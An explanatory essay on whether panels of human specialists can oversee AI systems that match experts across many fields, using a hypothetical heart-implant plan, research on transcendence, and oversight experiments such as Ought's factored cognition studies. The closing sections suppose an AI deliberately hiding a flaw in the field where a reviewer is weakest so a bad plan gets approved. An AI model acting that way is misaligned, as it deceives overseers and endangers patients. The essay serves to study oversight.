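# Superhuman breadth without superhuman depth, and whether panels of humans can oversee it

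## What does it mean to be superhuman in breadth but not in depth?

Superhuman breadth is the ability of a single AI system to work at expert level in more fields than any one person can master. Superhuman depth is the ability to outperform the best human experts within a field. A system could have breadth without depth. For example, it could match a good cardiologist at cardiology, a good patent lawyer at patent law, and specialists in a dozen other fields, without outperforming the best experts in any of them. It would still do things that no person can, because no one has expertise in all those fields. This would also make its work hard to check, since no one person could judge all of it, even if each part had an expert who could judge it.

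Suppose such a system writes a plan for a new medical device, a small implant that sits in an artery near the heart, measures blood pressure and alerts a doctor when a patient's heart failure is getting worse. The plan requires cardiology to decide where the implant sits and how large a rise in pressure should trigger the alert, and materials science to find a coating that won't cause clots during ten years in the bloodstream. It also requires statistics to work out how many patients a trial must enrol, patent law to avoid infringing competitors' patents, and software to turn the sensor's electrical signal into a pressure reading. A cardiologist trains for about a decade before practising independently, and the other four fields take years each. Someone might learn two of the five to a professional level, but a manufacturer couldn't count on hiring anyone who had learned them all.

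Checking the plan is no easier for one person than writing it. A statistician can confirm that 600 patients are enough if one in five of them will get worse during the trial, but that rate is a claim about heart failure, so the statistician has to trust the cardiologist on it. Such plans are fairly ordinary work for teams at device companies, so the system's output is superhuman only compared with one person.

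### Depth and breadth

Depth is how good a system is at one skill, compared with the best human experts in that skill. Breadth is how many skills one system has at expert level, compared with how many one person can have. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the two words in nearly this way to define levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person at most mental tasks). Its grid has performance, or depth, down the side and generality, or breadth, across the top. A system is "Competent" at a task if it does at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms all of those adults. To count as general at a given level, it has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on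 a few.

Simplifying the grid to two rows and two columns gives four combinations:

| | Few skills | More skills than any one person |
|---|---|---|
| No better than the best experts | a spelling and grammar checker | a hospital, taken as a single unit |
| Better than the best experts | a chess engine such as Stockfish | artificial superintelligence |

The chess engine has depth without breadth, and so does AlphaFold, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes can predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists. The boundary is fuzzy even for chess. That paper counts Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as superhuman, while Morris and colleagues put it one level lower. The most familiar example of breadth without depth is an institution. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman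 intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than anyone who works in it. This is true even if every doctor on the staff is merely good.

The rest of this discussion uses "broad system" to mean a single machine with all the skills of the hospital, the law firm and the software company. It equals some expert in every skill but exceeds the best expert in none. Whether the AI systems of 2026 fit that description is a separate question. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) briefly consider almost exactly this case in *From AGI to ASI*. They write that a system at human-expert level, but not above it, across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. They place it between AGI, which they set at the level of the median person, and superintelligence proper.

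Existing measurements don't identify broad systems very well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out their alternative, a five-level scale. The degree of generality matters for oversight because a system with five expert skills needs perhaps five people to check it, while a system with five thousand needs thousands.

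The choice of comparison group causes another difficulty. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. The comparison is with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also uses a well-educated adult as its standard. A system could beat 99% of such a sample at reasoning and still do much worse than a working statistician on a statistical problem, so a high score on these scales is weak evidence of depth relative to specialists.

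### Three ways to outperform one's teachers

It may seem strange that a machine which learns by imitating people could outperform all of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the phenomenon its name and a definition. Take $k$ experts. Faced with a question $x$, expert $i$ gives answer $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A reward function scores each answer, and $R(f)$ is the average score that $f$ earns over a set of test questions. A model $h$ learns by imitating the experts' pooled answers. The model achieves transcendence if

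$$R(h) > \max_{i} R(f_i).$$

In words: on the test as a whole, the model scores higher than the best single expert scores on the same test.

This inequality compares the model's average score over the whole test with each individual expert's, not with that of the experts working together. If the test covers many fields, every specialist does badly on most of it, so the model can have a higher average than any of them even if, for each question, some expert would have done at least as well.

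Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways in which a model can get there:

- Averaging out errors, which they call skill denoising. All the experts answer the same questions and make different mistakes, and the most common answer is right more often than any one of them.
- Choosing the right expert's knowledge, or skill selection. The experts know different things, and the model answers each question as the relevant expert would.
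- Composing knowledge from several experts, or skill generalization. No expert can answer the question, but the pieces of the answer are spread among them.

Averaging can make a model deeper than its sources, as Zhang and colleagues demonstrated with chess. A model that learned only from games between players rated 1000 or below played at a rating of about 1500 when it nearly always chose the move it considered most likely. A model that learned from players rated up to 1500 showed no such gain. The commentary *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* argues that the model is only extracting what the players collectively already had, and that this is not evidence of solutions beyond a human expert. That seems right, and the chess result also suggests that the gain from averaging disappears as the sources get better.

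Selection works differently, and some invented numbers show how. A cryptographer answers 90% of cryptography questions correctly and 30% of legal ones. For a lawyer the figures are the other way round. On a test that is half cryptography and half law, each scores 60%. Now let a model imitate their writings. If each subject's specialist wrote nine-tenths of the texts on it, the model gives the specialist's kind of answer nine times in ten, and scores $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84$ on both halves. If the two wrote equally often about everything, the model scores $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, no better than either of them. So the gain depends on people writing mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues prove a condition of this kind for two experts $a$ and $b$. With $r_x(f_a)$ for the average score of $a$ on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ for the chance that a text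 on $x$ comes from $a$, the model can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

that is, only if the expert who is better on a question also tends to be the one who writes about it.

They then tested selection on simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 1% or 10% of the facts in an artificial world. When there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects, the model got nearly every fact right.

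### The two-hop test

To test composition, Abreu and colleagues needed questions that could be answered only by combining several experts' knowledge. They kept the structure of a real database of facts but replaced all the names with fictional ones, so the model could not already have been trained on the facts. They divided the database into clusters and gave one to each simulated expert. They then generated paragraphs in which the experts stated their facts, and trained a small language model (Llama 3.2, with one billion parameters) on six million of them.

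A two-hop question joins two facts. Suppose one expert knows that the engineer Mara Voss works for Teldrin, and another, who has never heard of Voss, knows that Teldrin has its headquarters in Ostrev. Answering "In which city does Voss's employer have its headquarters?" requires both facts. If $g(a, r)$ is the entity that relation $r$ links to $a$, the answer is $g(g(\text{Voss}, \text{employer}), \text{headquarters})$. To teach the model the form of such questions, the experimenters trained it on up to 80,000 two-hop facts, each within a single expert's cluster. They then tested it on single facts, on 6,000 within-cluster two-hop questions held back from training, and on the questions of main interest, which crossed from one expert's cluster to another's and were all new to the model.

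The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly. On the crossing questions it got 34% right, against about 20% for shortcuts such as guessing the most common headquarters city. More varied phrasing in the paragraphs raised this to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate step ("Voss works for Teldrin") before answering raised it to over 60%. The model was tiny by 2026 standards, so these percentages don't show how well a frontier system combines medicine with law. The structure of the test still applies, as does the finding that a model can know every fact it needs and still fail to combine them.

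The broad system needs both selection and composition. Selection alone would give it an expert-level answer to any question that falls within a single field. The implant plan also requires composition, because the trial size depends on the cardiology and the alert depends on the coating. Averaging is optional, and if it made the system better than the best cardiologists, the system would no longer fit the description because it would have superhuman depth in cardiology.

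Composition also makes oversight hard. When a model selects, some expert could have given the same answer and can recognise it as right, so the model's score on each question $x$ is at most $\max_i r_x(f_i)$. When it averages, many of the experts would have given the same answer. When it composes, its score on a question can exceed that of every expert, and then no expert working alone can confirm the answer. For example, the person who knows Voss's employer can't check whether Ostrev is the right city.

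In this toy case, two experts can check the answer between them if the model writes down the intermediate step. One can check that Voss works for Teldrin, and the other can check where Teldrin has its headquarters. Abreu and colleagues point out that naming the middle step turns the model's composition problem into a selection problem, and it does the same for the people checking. But two-hop facts are unusually easy to check, because the answer is true if both links are true. Claims from cardiology and materials science don't always combine so simply.

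### One expert or n experts

Beating every individual is a weaker achievement than beating people who work together, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo has a notation that distinguishes the two. A t-AGI is a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time $t$ for each task. A one-minute AGI would beat them at answering questions about a short passage of text, and a one-month AGI would beat them at supervising a large project or becoming proficient in a new field. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of $n$ people working together for time $t$. Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean something like a (one year, eight billion)-AGI.

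On a purely cardiological task, the broad system need not beat the best cardiologist. On the implant plan, it beats any one person who has a month or even a year. Given several decades, a gifted person might learn all five fields, which is why the comparison includes $t$. Against five people with the right training and a year to work, the system's only advantage may be speed. Its superiority therefore lies entirely in tasks that span fields, and it should shrink as $n$ grows. It may not disappear entirely, because even the best-chosen group of $n$ people, which the definition allows, has to talk to each other, while the broad system has all the knowledge in one place.

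The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and does best at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence, in the reading group summary *Superintelligence 5*, can carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond people in practice, even if it has no advantage in skill or speed on tasks that people already manage. Bostrom also describes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human does but faster. Companies resemble collective superintelligences, but none meets Bostrom's bar, which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives as performance that "vastly outstrips" every current cognitive system across many very general domains.

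AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, illustrates the difference with two examples. A company can design every part of a smartphone because the work divides into pieces small enough for one person to understand. Ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, which Einstein managed, because that work did not divide into such pieces. The second example is a thought experiment, not evidence.

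The broad system could fall on either side. If its work resembles the smartphone, it is doing what a good company does, and a group of people could in principle follow everything it did. If some of its work depends on considering cardiology, chemistry and software together in a way that no division of labour can reproduce, it resembles the quality kind, even though it is no better than people at any single skill. This depends somewhat on the definition, since EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* requires a system to be "qualitatively much more intelligent" than a typical human mind, and breadth alone might not qualify. The broad system beats every individual at work that spans fields. Does it also beat a well-organised group whose members have the same skills between them?

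Genewein and colleagues would call a system superintelligent if it reliably outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. The description of the broad system doesn't imply that it could do that.

### Judging the work

Safety depends on whether people can oversee the system, which is a narrower task than competing with it as a rival design team. Oversight means judging an AI system's work well enough to correct it, to train the system on those judgements, or to refuse the work. Overseers have to be able to tell whether the implant plan is sound, even if they couldn't have produced it. Scalable oversight methods are meant to keep human judgement of AI work reliable when the AI is more capable than the people judging it. People usually picture an AI that exceeds its judges in depth, like a chess engine that plays a move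 whose point no grandmaster can see. The broad system exceeds its judges in breadth, which suggests adding more judges as a remedy. A panel is a group of people with different specialities who together examine an AI system's work.

Can a panel reliably judge the work of a broad system? The answer turns on two conditions.

A panel has coverage if, for every skill the system uses, some member is at least as good as the system. This is always possible in principle for a system that is superhuman only in breadth, because it doesn't exceed the best human expert in any single skill. No panel can cover a chess engine, since nobody plays at its level. In practice, the right expert may be busy, expensive or one of very few people who understand the subject, and a plan that draws on forty skills may need forty panel members.

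The other condition is that the work contains no cross-field errors. A cross-field error is a flaw that no single field's expert can see, because it appears only when claims from two or more fields are combined. In the implant example, even a panel with all five specialists could miss one. The plan mentions that the coating stiffens a little during its first year in the body. The materials scientist approves this, since the stiffer coating is just as strong and causes no more clots. The software engineer approves the code that turns the sensor's signal into a pressure reading, since it uses constants set at the factory, which is a sound way to treat a stable sensor. But a stiffer coating passes on less of the artery's pressure to the sensor, so after a year the implant reads too low and the alert comes too late. The trial would not reveal this because it lasts six months, which the statistician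 correctly found is long enough to count the outcomes that the cardiologist asked for.

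## Do the AI systems of 2026 fit the description?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the obvious candidates for a broad system. They learn from a large share of everything people have written, and one person could read only a tiny fraction of that. If breadth alone made a system superhuman, one might expect these models to have been making discoveries for years by combining findings that no single reader had seen together.

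Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* reproduces a question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that was widely discussed in February 2025. Patel asked why models with nearly all of human knowledge in memory had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure. The blog's author had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". By the time of the post the author was less sure, and Patel reported that nobody had given a good answer.

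The two-hop experiment by Abreu and colleagues suggests that part of the explanation is that a model can know the facts and still fail to combine them. The joke may also have been partly right, because a model asked about migraines will mostly answer as a neurologist would, and nothing in the question prompts it to consider other fields.

One idea about what to ask comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who describes on the blog Overcoming Bias a career spent applying the established tools of some fields to the problems of others. Someone who knows $N$ fields can look for such uses at $N(N-1)/2$ intersections, so five fields offer 10 pairs and forty offer 780. Hanson thinks academia neglects this work. Organisers of an event on the overlap of two fields usually invite the most prestigious people from each, rather than specialists in the overlap, who tend to have less prestige. Each field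 also has an expert version, which its members use among themselves, and a public version for everyone else. Researchers in one field won't accept an argument that uses another field's expert version if it differs from the public version they know.

As a result, Hanson argues, fields have long contradicted each other on important topics. A language model could look for conflicts between pairs of distant fields, work out a more consistent view and repeat the process. Hanson expects many obstacles and says models may not yet reason well enough.

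Hanson gives no example of such a contradiction, but the implant plan contains one. Its software treats the sensor as stable, while its materials science implies that the sensor's readings will drift. A system that could do what Hanson proposes could find that error in its own plan, if it was trying to get the plan right. People would find it much harder to check every pair of skills. Five thousand skills make about 12.5 million pairs, and at one hour per pair, one reviewer would need more than 6,000 working years. Hanson's point about expert and public versions also applies to panels, where a member might reject a correct claim because it conflicts with a simplified picture of someone else's field.

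### Results that joined distant fields

By late 2026 Patel's question had an answer, at least in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. According to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick in the solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he said "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does) with an object that is roughly a stack of smooth sheets, plus a way to measure how the sheets are distributed. This construction comes from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave on average over long times. Sauer had used it with Sabine Braun in a paper on the curvature of spaces, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. Both papers appear in both solutions.

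Sauer called the solutions deeply creative. This first reaction came within days of the release, so it is better evidence of where the idea came from than of whether the proofs are right. By this account, the credit is shared, because Sauer had already carried the trick from ergodic theory into other subjects and the model took it to two more places.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the whole release covered 372 problems, with full solutions to 63% and solutions to special cases of another 27%. For 42%, the release also included a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. People who know the field have to read the arguments that have no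 Lean proof to check whether they are correct.

An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved problem 1196 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. The model's solution was written in terms of whole numbers, as Erdős's question was, but Terence Tao observed that it implicitly linked numbers with probability. Jared Lichtman, who had proved a well-known conjecture about primitive sets after four years of work, said the proof was from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume of perfect proofs. Daniel Litt called the result "reasonably interesting", which was more than Litt would say for earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. Litt was puzzled, much as Patel had been, that systems with superhuman knowledge of mathematics weren't already making big discoveries.

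Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes another AI proof of a major Erdős problem. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and within weeks people had improved on it. Improving a proof is a more demanding check than approving it, because it is hard to do without understanding the proof.

These cases show that AI systems can combine knowledge from separate fields and that specialists can follow the result. They are much weaker evidence about whether panels can oversee such systems. A mathematical proof has to state every assumption it uses, so if it joins two branches, someone can check the step that joins them. In the implant case, by contrast, the software relied on the coating leaving the sensor's readings unchanged, but the plan never stated that assumption. Also, none of these results is the kind Patel asked about, a medical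 discovery that had gone unnoticed in the literature.

### More depth than the description allows

In mathematics, the AI systems of late 2026 are too deep to fit the description. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of solutions by AI systems and by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic resolved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with far-reaching consequences for prime numbers, working with Claude models that the company uses internally.

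Breadth could explain some of this. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists results by a single OpenAI model, Astra, in high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory, quantum complexity, lattice cryptography and combinatorics. Few if any people do research in all six. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI found its 372 solutions by posing about 4,000 problems to a model, a success rate of 9%. No mathematician could seriously attempt 4,000 problems from across mathematics. Specialists may also have failed at some of them only because they didn't know the right trick, in which case the model's advantage was broader knowledge and not necessarily greater skill.

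A count of solved problems can't show which of the two explanations is right. But the problems at the top of djbinder's list are famous, and people from several branches have worked on many of them with different tools. It's hard to believe that a third of them needed only someone who had read more widely. The AI results also aren't mainly counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim and can sometimes be found by patient search. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

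AI systems had shown this depth before the autumn. In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI judged that, as of July 2026, they had already made highly significant contributions to mathematics on their own. Its example is the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved the main conjecture about this problem. OpenAI's *Milestone* page dates the result to 20 May and describes the problem as 80 years old.

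Even within mathematics, this depth has limits. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five AI models on 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, which Bloom chose from 652 for their interest and difficulty. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, but that still means it solved about two problems that mathematicians had not.

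This matters for oversight because coverage fails here, as it does for a chess engine. Mathematicians can still check the proofs, because checking a proof is usually easier than finding one and software such as Lean can do much of the checking. Few other fields have a comparable tool.

### Less reliable than ordinary people

The description also fails in the other direction. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people can answer without special training. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

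On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The exam also measures consistency, and the difference between the two measures matters. If a model has probability $p$ of answering correctly on each try, and its tries are independent, then over $k$ tries

$$P(\text{at least one correct}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all correct}) = p^k.$$

With $p = 0.97$ and $k = 4$, the first is almost exactly 1 and the second is about 0.89. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four close variants and measured how often a model succeeded consistently across repeated tries and variants. The top five models averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in several tries was enough, all five reached 100%, so they could answer the questions, but not reliably. Among all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from about 8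 to 80 percentage points.

The exam makes models look worse than they are at easy tasks in general. Its designers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. Visual perception also accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text. Still, even the best models can't be relied on to repeat a correct count of the mugs, which a person can generally do.

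A panel can easily catch mistakes like these if anyone looks for them. Suppose the system misreads one label on a chart of coating tests. Any of the five specialists could spot the error by looking at the chart, but the statistician and the lawyer might reasonably assume that the materials scientist had checked it. The materials scientist might not expect such a mistake from a system that can design a coating.

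### Uneven performance within one job

Performance also varies a great deal on ordinary skilled work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents (models that carry out many-step programming tasks by themselves) complete research tasks without human help. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at one part of an AI company's research work, monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of the time at another, writing the code that runs finished models for users.

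Success also depends on the length of the task. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) that between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they give the agents, so the rise may not be due to better ability alone. Similarly, the gap between 79% and 25% may partly reflect a difference in difficulty between the two kinds of task. There is also no human success rate for comparison, and engineers routinely get help from colleagues. Even so, an engineer who needed someone to step in on three out of four assignments would not usually count as an expert in that kind of work.

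In its September report under the same title, OpenAI says the agents have reached the level of a "research intern". OpenAI means they can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Whether these agents equal some expert at AI research depends on how finely one divides the job. They match a competent professional at some of its component skills, which include monitoring, serving code and choosing experiments, but not at others. A single score for AI research averages these together and hides both the strengths and the weaknesses, so an overseer needs the finer division to know which parts of the work to distrust.

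### Why the idealised system is still useful

The leading AI systems of 2026 therefore don't fit the description "equal to some expert in every skill, better than the best in none". They are better than the best experts at some mathematics, and worse than experts at reading pictures and some kinds of programming. The description may be closer to true for professional work such as the cardiology and patent law in the implant plan, where the better test is studies in which professionals grade AI output. There is good evidence from mathematics for the other part of the description, that the system combines its skills.

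The idealised system is still worth analysing because it isolates the effect of breadth on oversight. Suppose a panel approves a flawed implant plan from a real system. The flaw might be in a statistical argument too advanced for the panel's statistician, or in how the coating and the software interact. A better statistician, if one exists, might catch the first flaw but would be no more likely to catch the second. With the idealised system, a panel can in principle always include experts who can follow the work in each field, so excessive depth can't explain why a careful panel fails.

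If careful panels can't oversee a system that is merely broad, they are unlikely to be able to oversee a real system that is just as broad and also deeper. Success with the merely broad system would be reassuring only for the fields in which real systems have not yet passed the best human experts, and there were fewer of those fields as 2026 went on.

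## Why might a panel of specialists be enough?

Since a broad system never exceeds the best experts in any one field, its overseers could divide its work by field, give each part to someone who knows the field, and accept the whole if nobody finds a fault. The argument that this would work has five premises:

1. Every step of the system's work uses some skill.
2. For every skill the system uses, some human is at least as good.
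3. Checking a step is no harder than producing it.
4. People can divide the work into such steps and check each one separately.
5. If every step is sound, the whole is sound.

Therefore, a panel with coverage can check the whole.

The definition of a broad system nearly guarantees that each step uses a skill some human has. Real systems already don't always meet this condition in parts of mathematics, and they could fail to meet it less obviously elsewhere. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI research may come to rely on concepts foreign to people, or on rules of thumb that a model learned from patterns in vast amounts of data. No profession has the skills such steps would use.

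Combining fields raises a related problem. If working out how a coating's stiffness affects a constant in the software is a separate skill, the panel needs a member who has it, but the definition guarantees experts only in each field separately.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking work is often much easier than doing it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes far longer to solve than to verify. Ought is a non-profit that studied how people can delegate open-ended questions to experts they can't fully check. Even without a shortcut, an expert can redo a step and compare the results. A statistician who doubts the implant's trial size, for example, can calculate it again. Checking a step should therefore take no more work than redoing it, but only if the step has one right answer. Two good cardiologists might choose different pressure thresholds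 for the alert, and the difference wouldn't show that either was wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A human who is as good as the system doesn't help if both are wrong in the same way. One example Bowkis and colleagues give is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have had full coverage and would probably have approved a plan that relied on the aether.

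Checking also takes time. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that humans would eventually understand any particular action in the more central case, but don't have time to study each one for that long. People usually imagine an AI whose actions humans could never understand, which he thinks is the wrong difficulty to focus on. For early powerful models that aren't much smarter than people, he finds it implausible that a dangerous action would escape notice if the project spent its whole budget examining it, but very plausible that it would with a realistic budget per action.

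The broad system is the clearest case of what Shlegeris describes, since experts can follow its work in every field. Five specialists who each work 1,600 hours a year can give 400 plans 20 hours each, or four hours per specialist. If four hours is too short to find a subtle flaw, the remedy is to hire more specialists or approve fewer plans. A correct verdict may also come too late to be useful. On this view, oversight is possible but requires more staff or slows the work, which is more hopeful than having no method at all.

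### Trees of people

The best-known proposal for overseeing AI by dividing the work is alignment researcher Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). Someone has a question too large to answer alone, like which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. They ask several copies of an AI model smaller questions, such as what each design would cost, which passengers it would serve badly and how often it would break down, then weigh the answers and reach a conclusion. The model learns to imitate the team's conclusions, and the person repeats the process with copies of the improved model, which can handle larger subquestions.

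Christiano calls the ideal version HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with help from a machine that answers exactly as that person would with help from the same machine. This makes a tree of copies of one person, each working on a small part of the question. If each person consults five copies and the tree goes four levels below the first person, it has $1+5+25+125+625=781$ members. Christiano has said he doesn't know whether AI systems that approximate HCH would be as capable as the machine learning they use.

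A panel doesn't have to break a problem down nearly as far as HCH does. All the members of HCH are the same person, so unless that person is a cardiologist, HCH has to break cardiology into pieces that a non-cardiologist can handle. The implant panel can give all the cardiology to a cardiologist for a month. Panels could therefore work even if HCH doesn't.

Christiano and colleagues trained models on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and got results almost as good as those from training on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split the problems into parts, and they say the experiments don't show whether humans can do the same with interesting real-world tasks. For that, they appeal to human organisations, which often do much better than individuals.

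Organisations also supervise people whose work their managers couldn't do. *Supervising unreliable experts*, a blog post by yondonfu, lists four of their methods: reporting hierarchies, peer review, red teaming (asking someone to attack a plan) and retrospectives after a project ends. Managers who use these methods learn enough about a field to ask better questions. The head of a device company can approve the implant without understanding the coating, because another materials scientist has reviewed it and the company has seen earlier coatings succeed or fail.

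This is good evidence that a group's combined expertise can replace one person's, though a panel's job is harder in two respects. The people who check a company's plan have usually spent months in meetings with its writers, while a panel may receive a finished plan. Retrospectives also depend on surviving the failures, a point Bowkis and colleagues make about research on whether an AI is safe to deploy, where the first serious mistake could be a catastrophe.

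### What happened when people saw only one part

Factored cognition is the idea that people or machines can do complex thinking by splitting it into small tasks, each solvable without knowledge of the whole. In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tested a version of it on mathematical programming puzzles. Each worked for ten minutes in a shared document and code editor, then handed over to someone who hadn't seen the work. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that the programmers started 40 problems and solved four, in 48 hours of work. One person would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

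The longest chain had 41 people and probably failed because of a single wrong line of code that nobody corrected. Ten minutes was too short for a player to understand both the problem and the program, and having many players didn't make up for that. The relay went better when someone left the next player a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans don't conclude much from the low success rate, since the players were inexperienced and thinly spread over the problems.

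Ought then turned from producing answers to judging them. A judge had to decide which of two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead, was right about a music review. The judge could read at most 650 characters, far less than the full review, but could ask up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who faced the same choice about its answer. By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. One extreme case grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and had no answer after two months.

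Ought (2020) produced clearer numbers in a later experiment. It asked experts to read a Roger Ebert film review and make a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. Each expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. Judges who hadn't read the review then saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed. This weakest-link rule is also the natural one for a panel.

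Ought analysed 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method approved 11 claims, ten of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and the results were sensitive to them. When each step was scored by the 25th percentile of its judgements and the pass mark was 50%, nine false claims passed. In eight of those nine, the judges had overlooked missing evidence.

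These conditions are harder than those a panel would face. The judges were not specialists, they saw only a fragment, and the second expert could object only by quoting the review. The experiment therefore doesn't show that panels fail. But anyone who sees only one part will struggle to notice missing evidence, and a cardiologist who reads only the cardiology could easily make the same mistake.

### How many flaws get through?

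Even if all five premises hold, specialists make mistakes. Suppose each specialist catches a flaw in their own field with probability $p$, and a plan contains $m$ flaws that they catch or miss independently. Then

$$P(\text{at least one flaw gets through}) = 1 - p^m.$$

If each panel member is 90% reliable ($p = 0.9$) and there are three flaws, the panel misses at least one flaw with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, or about 27% of the time.

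A second specialist in each field helps most if the two err independently. Both then miss a given flaw only $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of the time, so the chance that at least one of the three flaws gets through falls to $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3%. But two cardiologists may have read the same textbooks and trust the same outdated trial. If the second misses half of the flaws that the first misses, both miss a given flaw 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the three gets through is about 14%. If they miss the same flaws, that chance stays at about 27%.

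| Flaws in the plan | One specialist per field | Two who err independently | Two who share half their misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 40% |
| 40 | 99% | 33% | 87% |

The bottom row matters because a broad system can use many skills. If a plan draws on forty fields and has one flaw in each, a panel with one specialist per field will almost certainly miss some of the flaws.

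More reviewers also mean more false alarms. If each specialist independently objects to a sound part 5% of the time, a panel of five that requires unanimous approval rejects 23% of perfect plans, and a panel of ten rejects 40%. Ought's weakest-link rule had the same problem. False alarms are one reason for members to discuss an objection before they reject a plan. The discussion takes time, but that is a much smaller loss than a patient's life.

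### Flaws that aren't random

The 90% figure is an average over the flaws a specialist typically meets, so it applies to honest mistakes, which are as likely to occur where the specialist is alert as anywhere else. Suppose the chances of catching a flaw in the implant's five fields are 98%, 97%, 95%, 95% and 65%, which average 90%. But a system trying to get a bad plan approved will put the flaw in the last field and choose a kind that this specialist rarely notices, so adding a second cardiologist would not help.

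Flaws can collect where a panel is likely to miss them, even without any such intention. If a system learns from the panel's approval, corrections remove the flaws the panel notices and leave the rest. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure and expect it to concentrate an AI's errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

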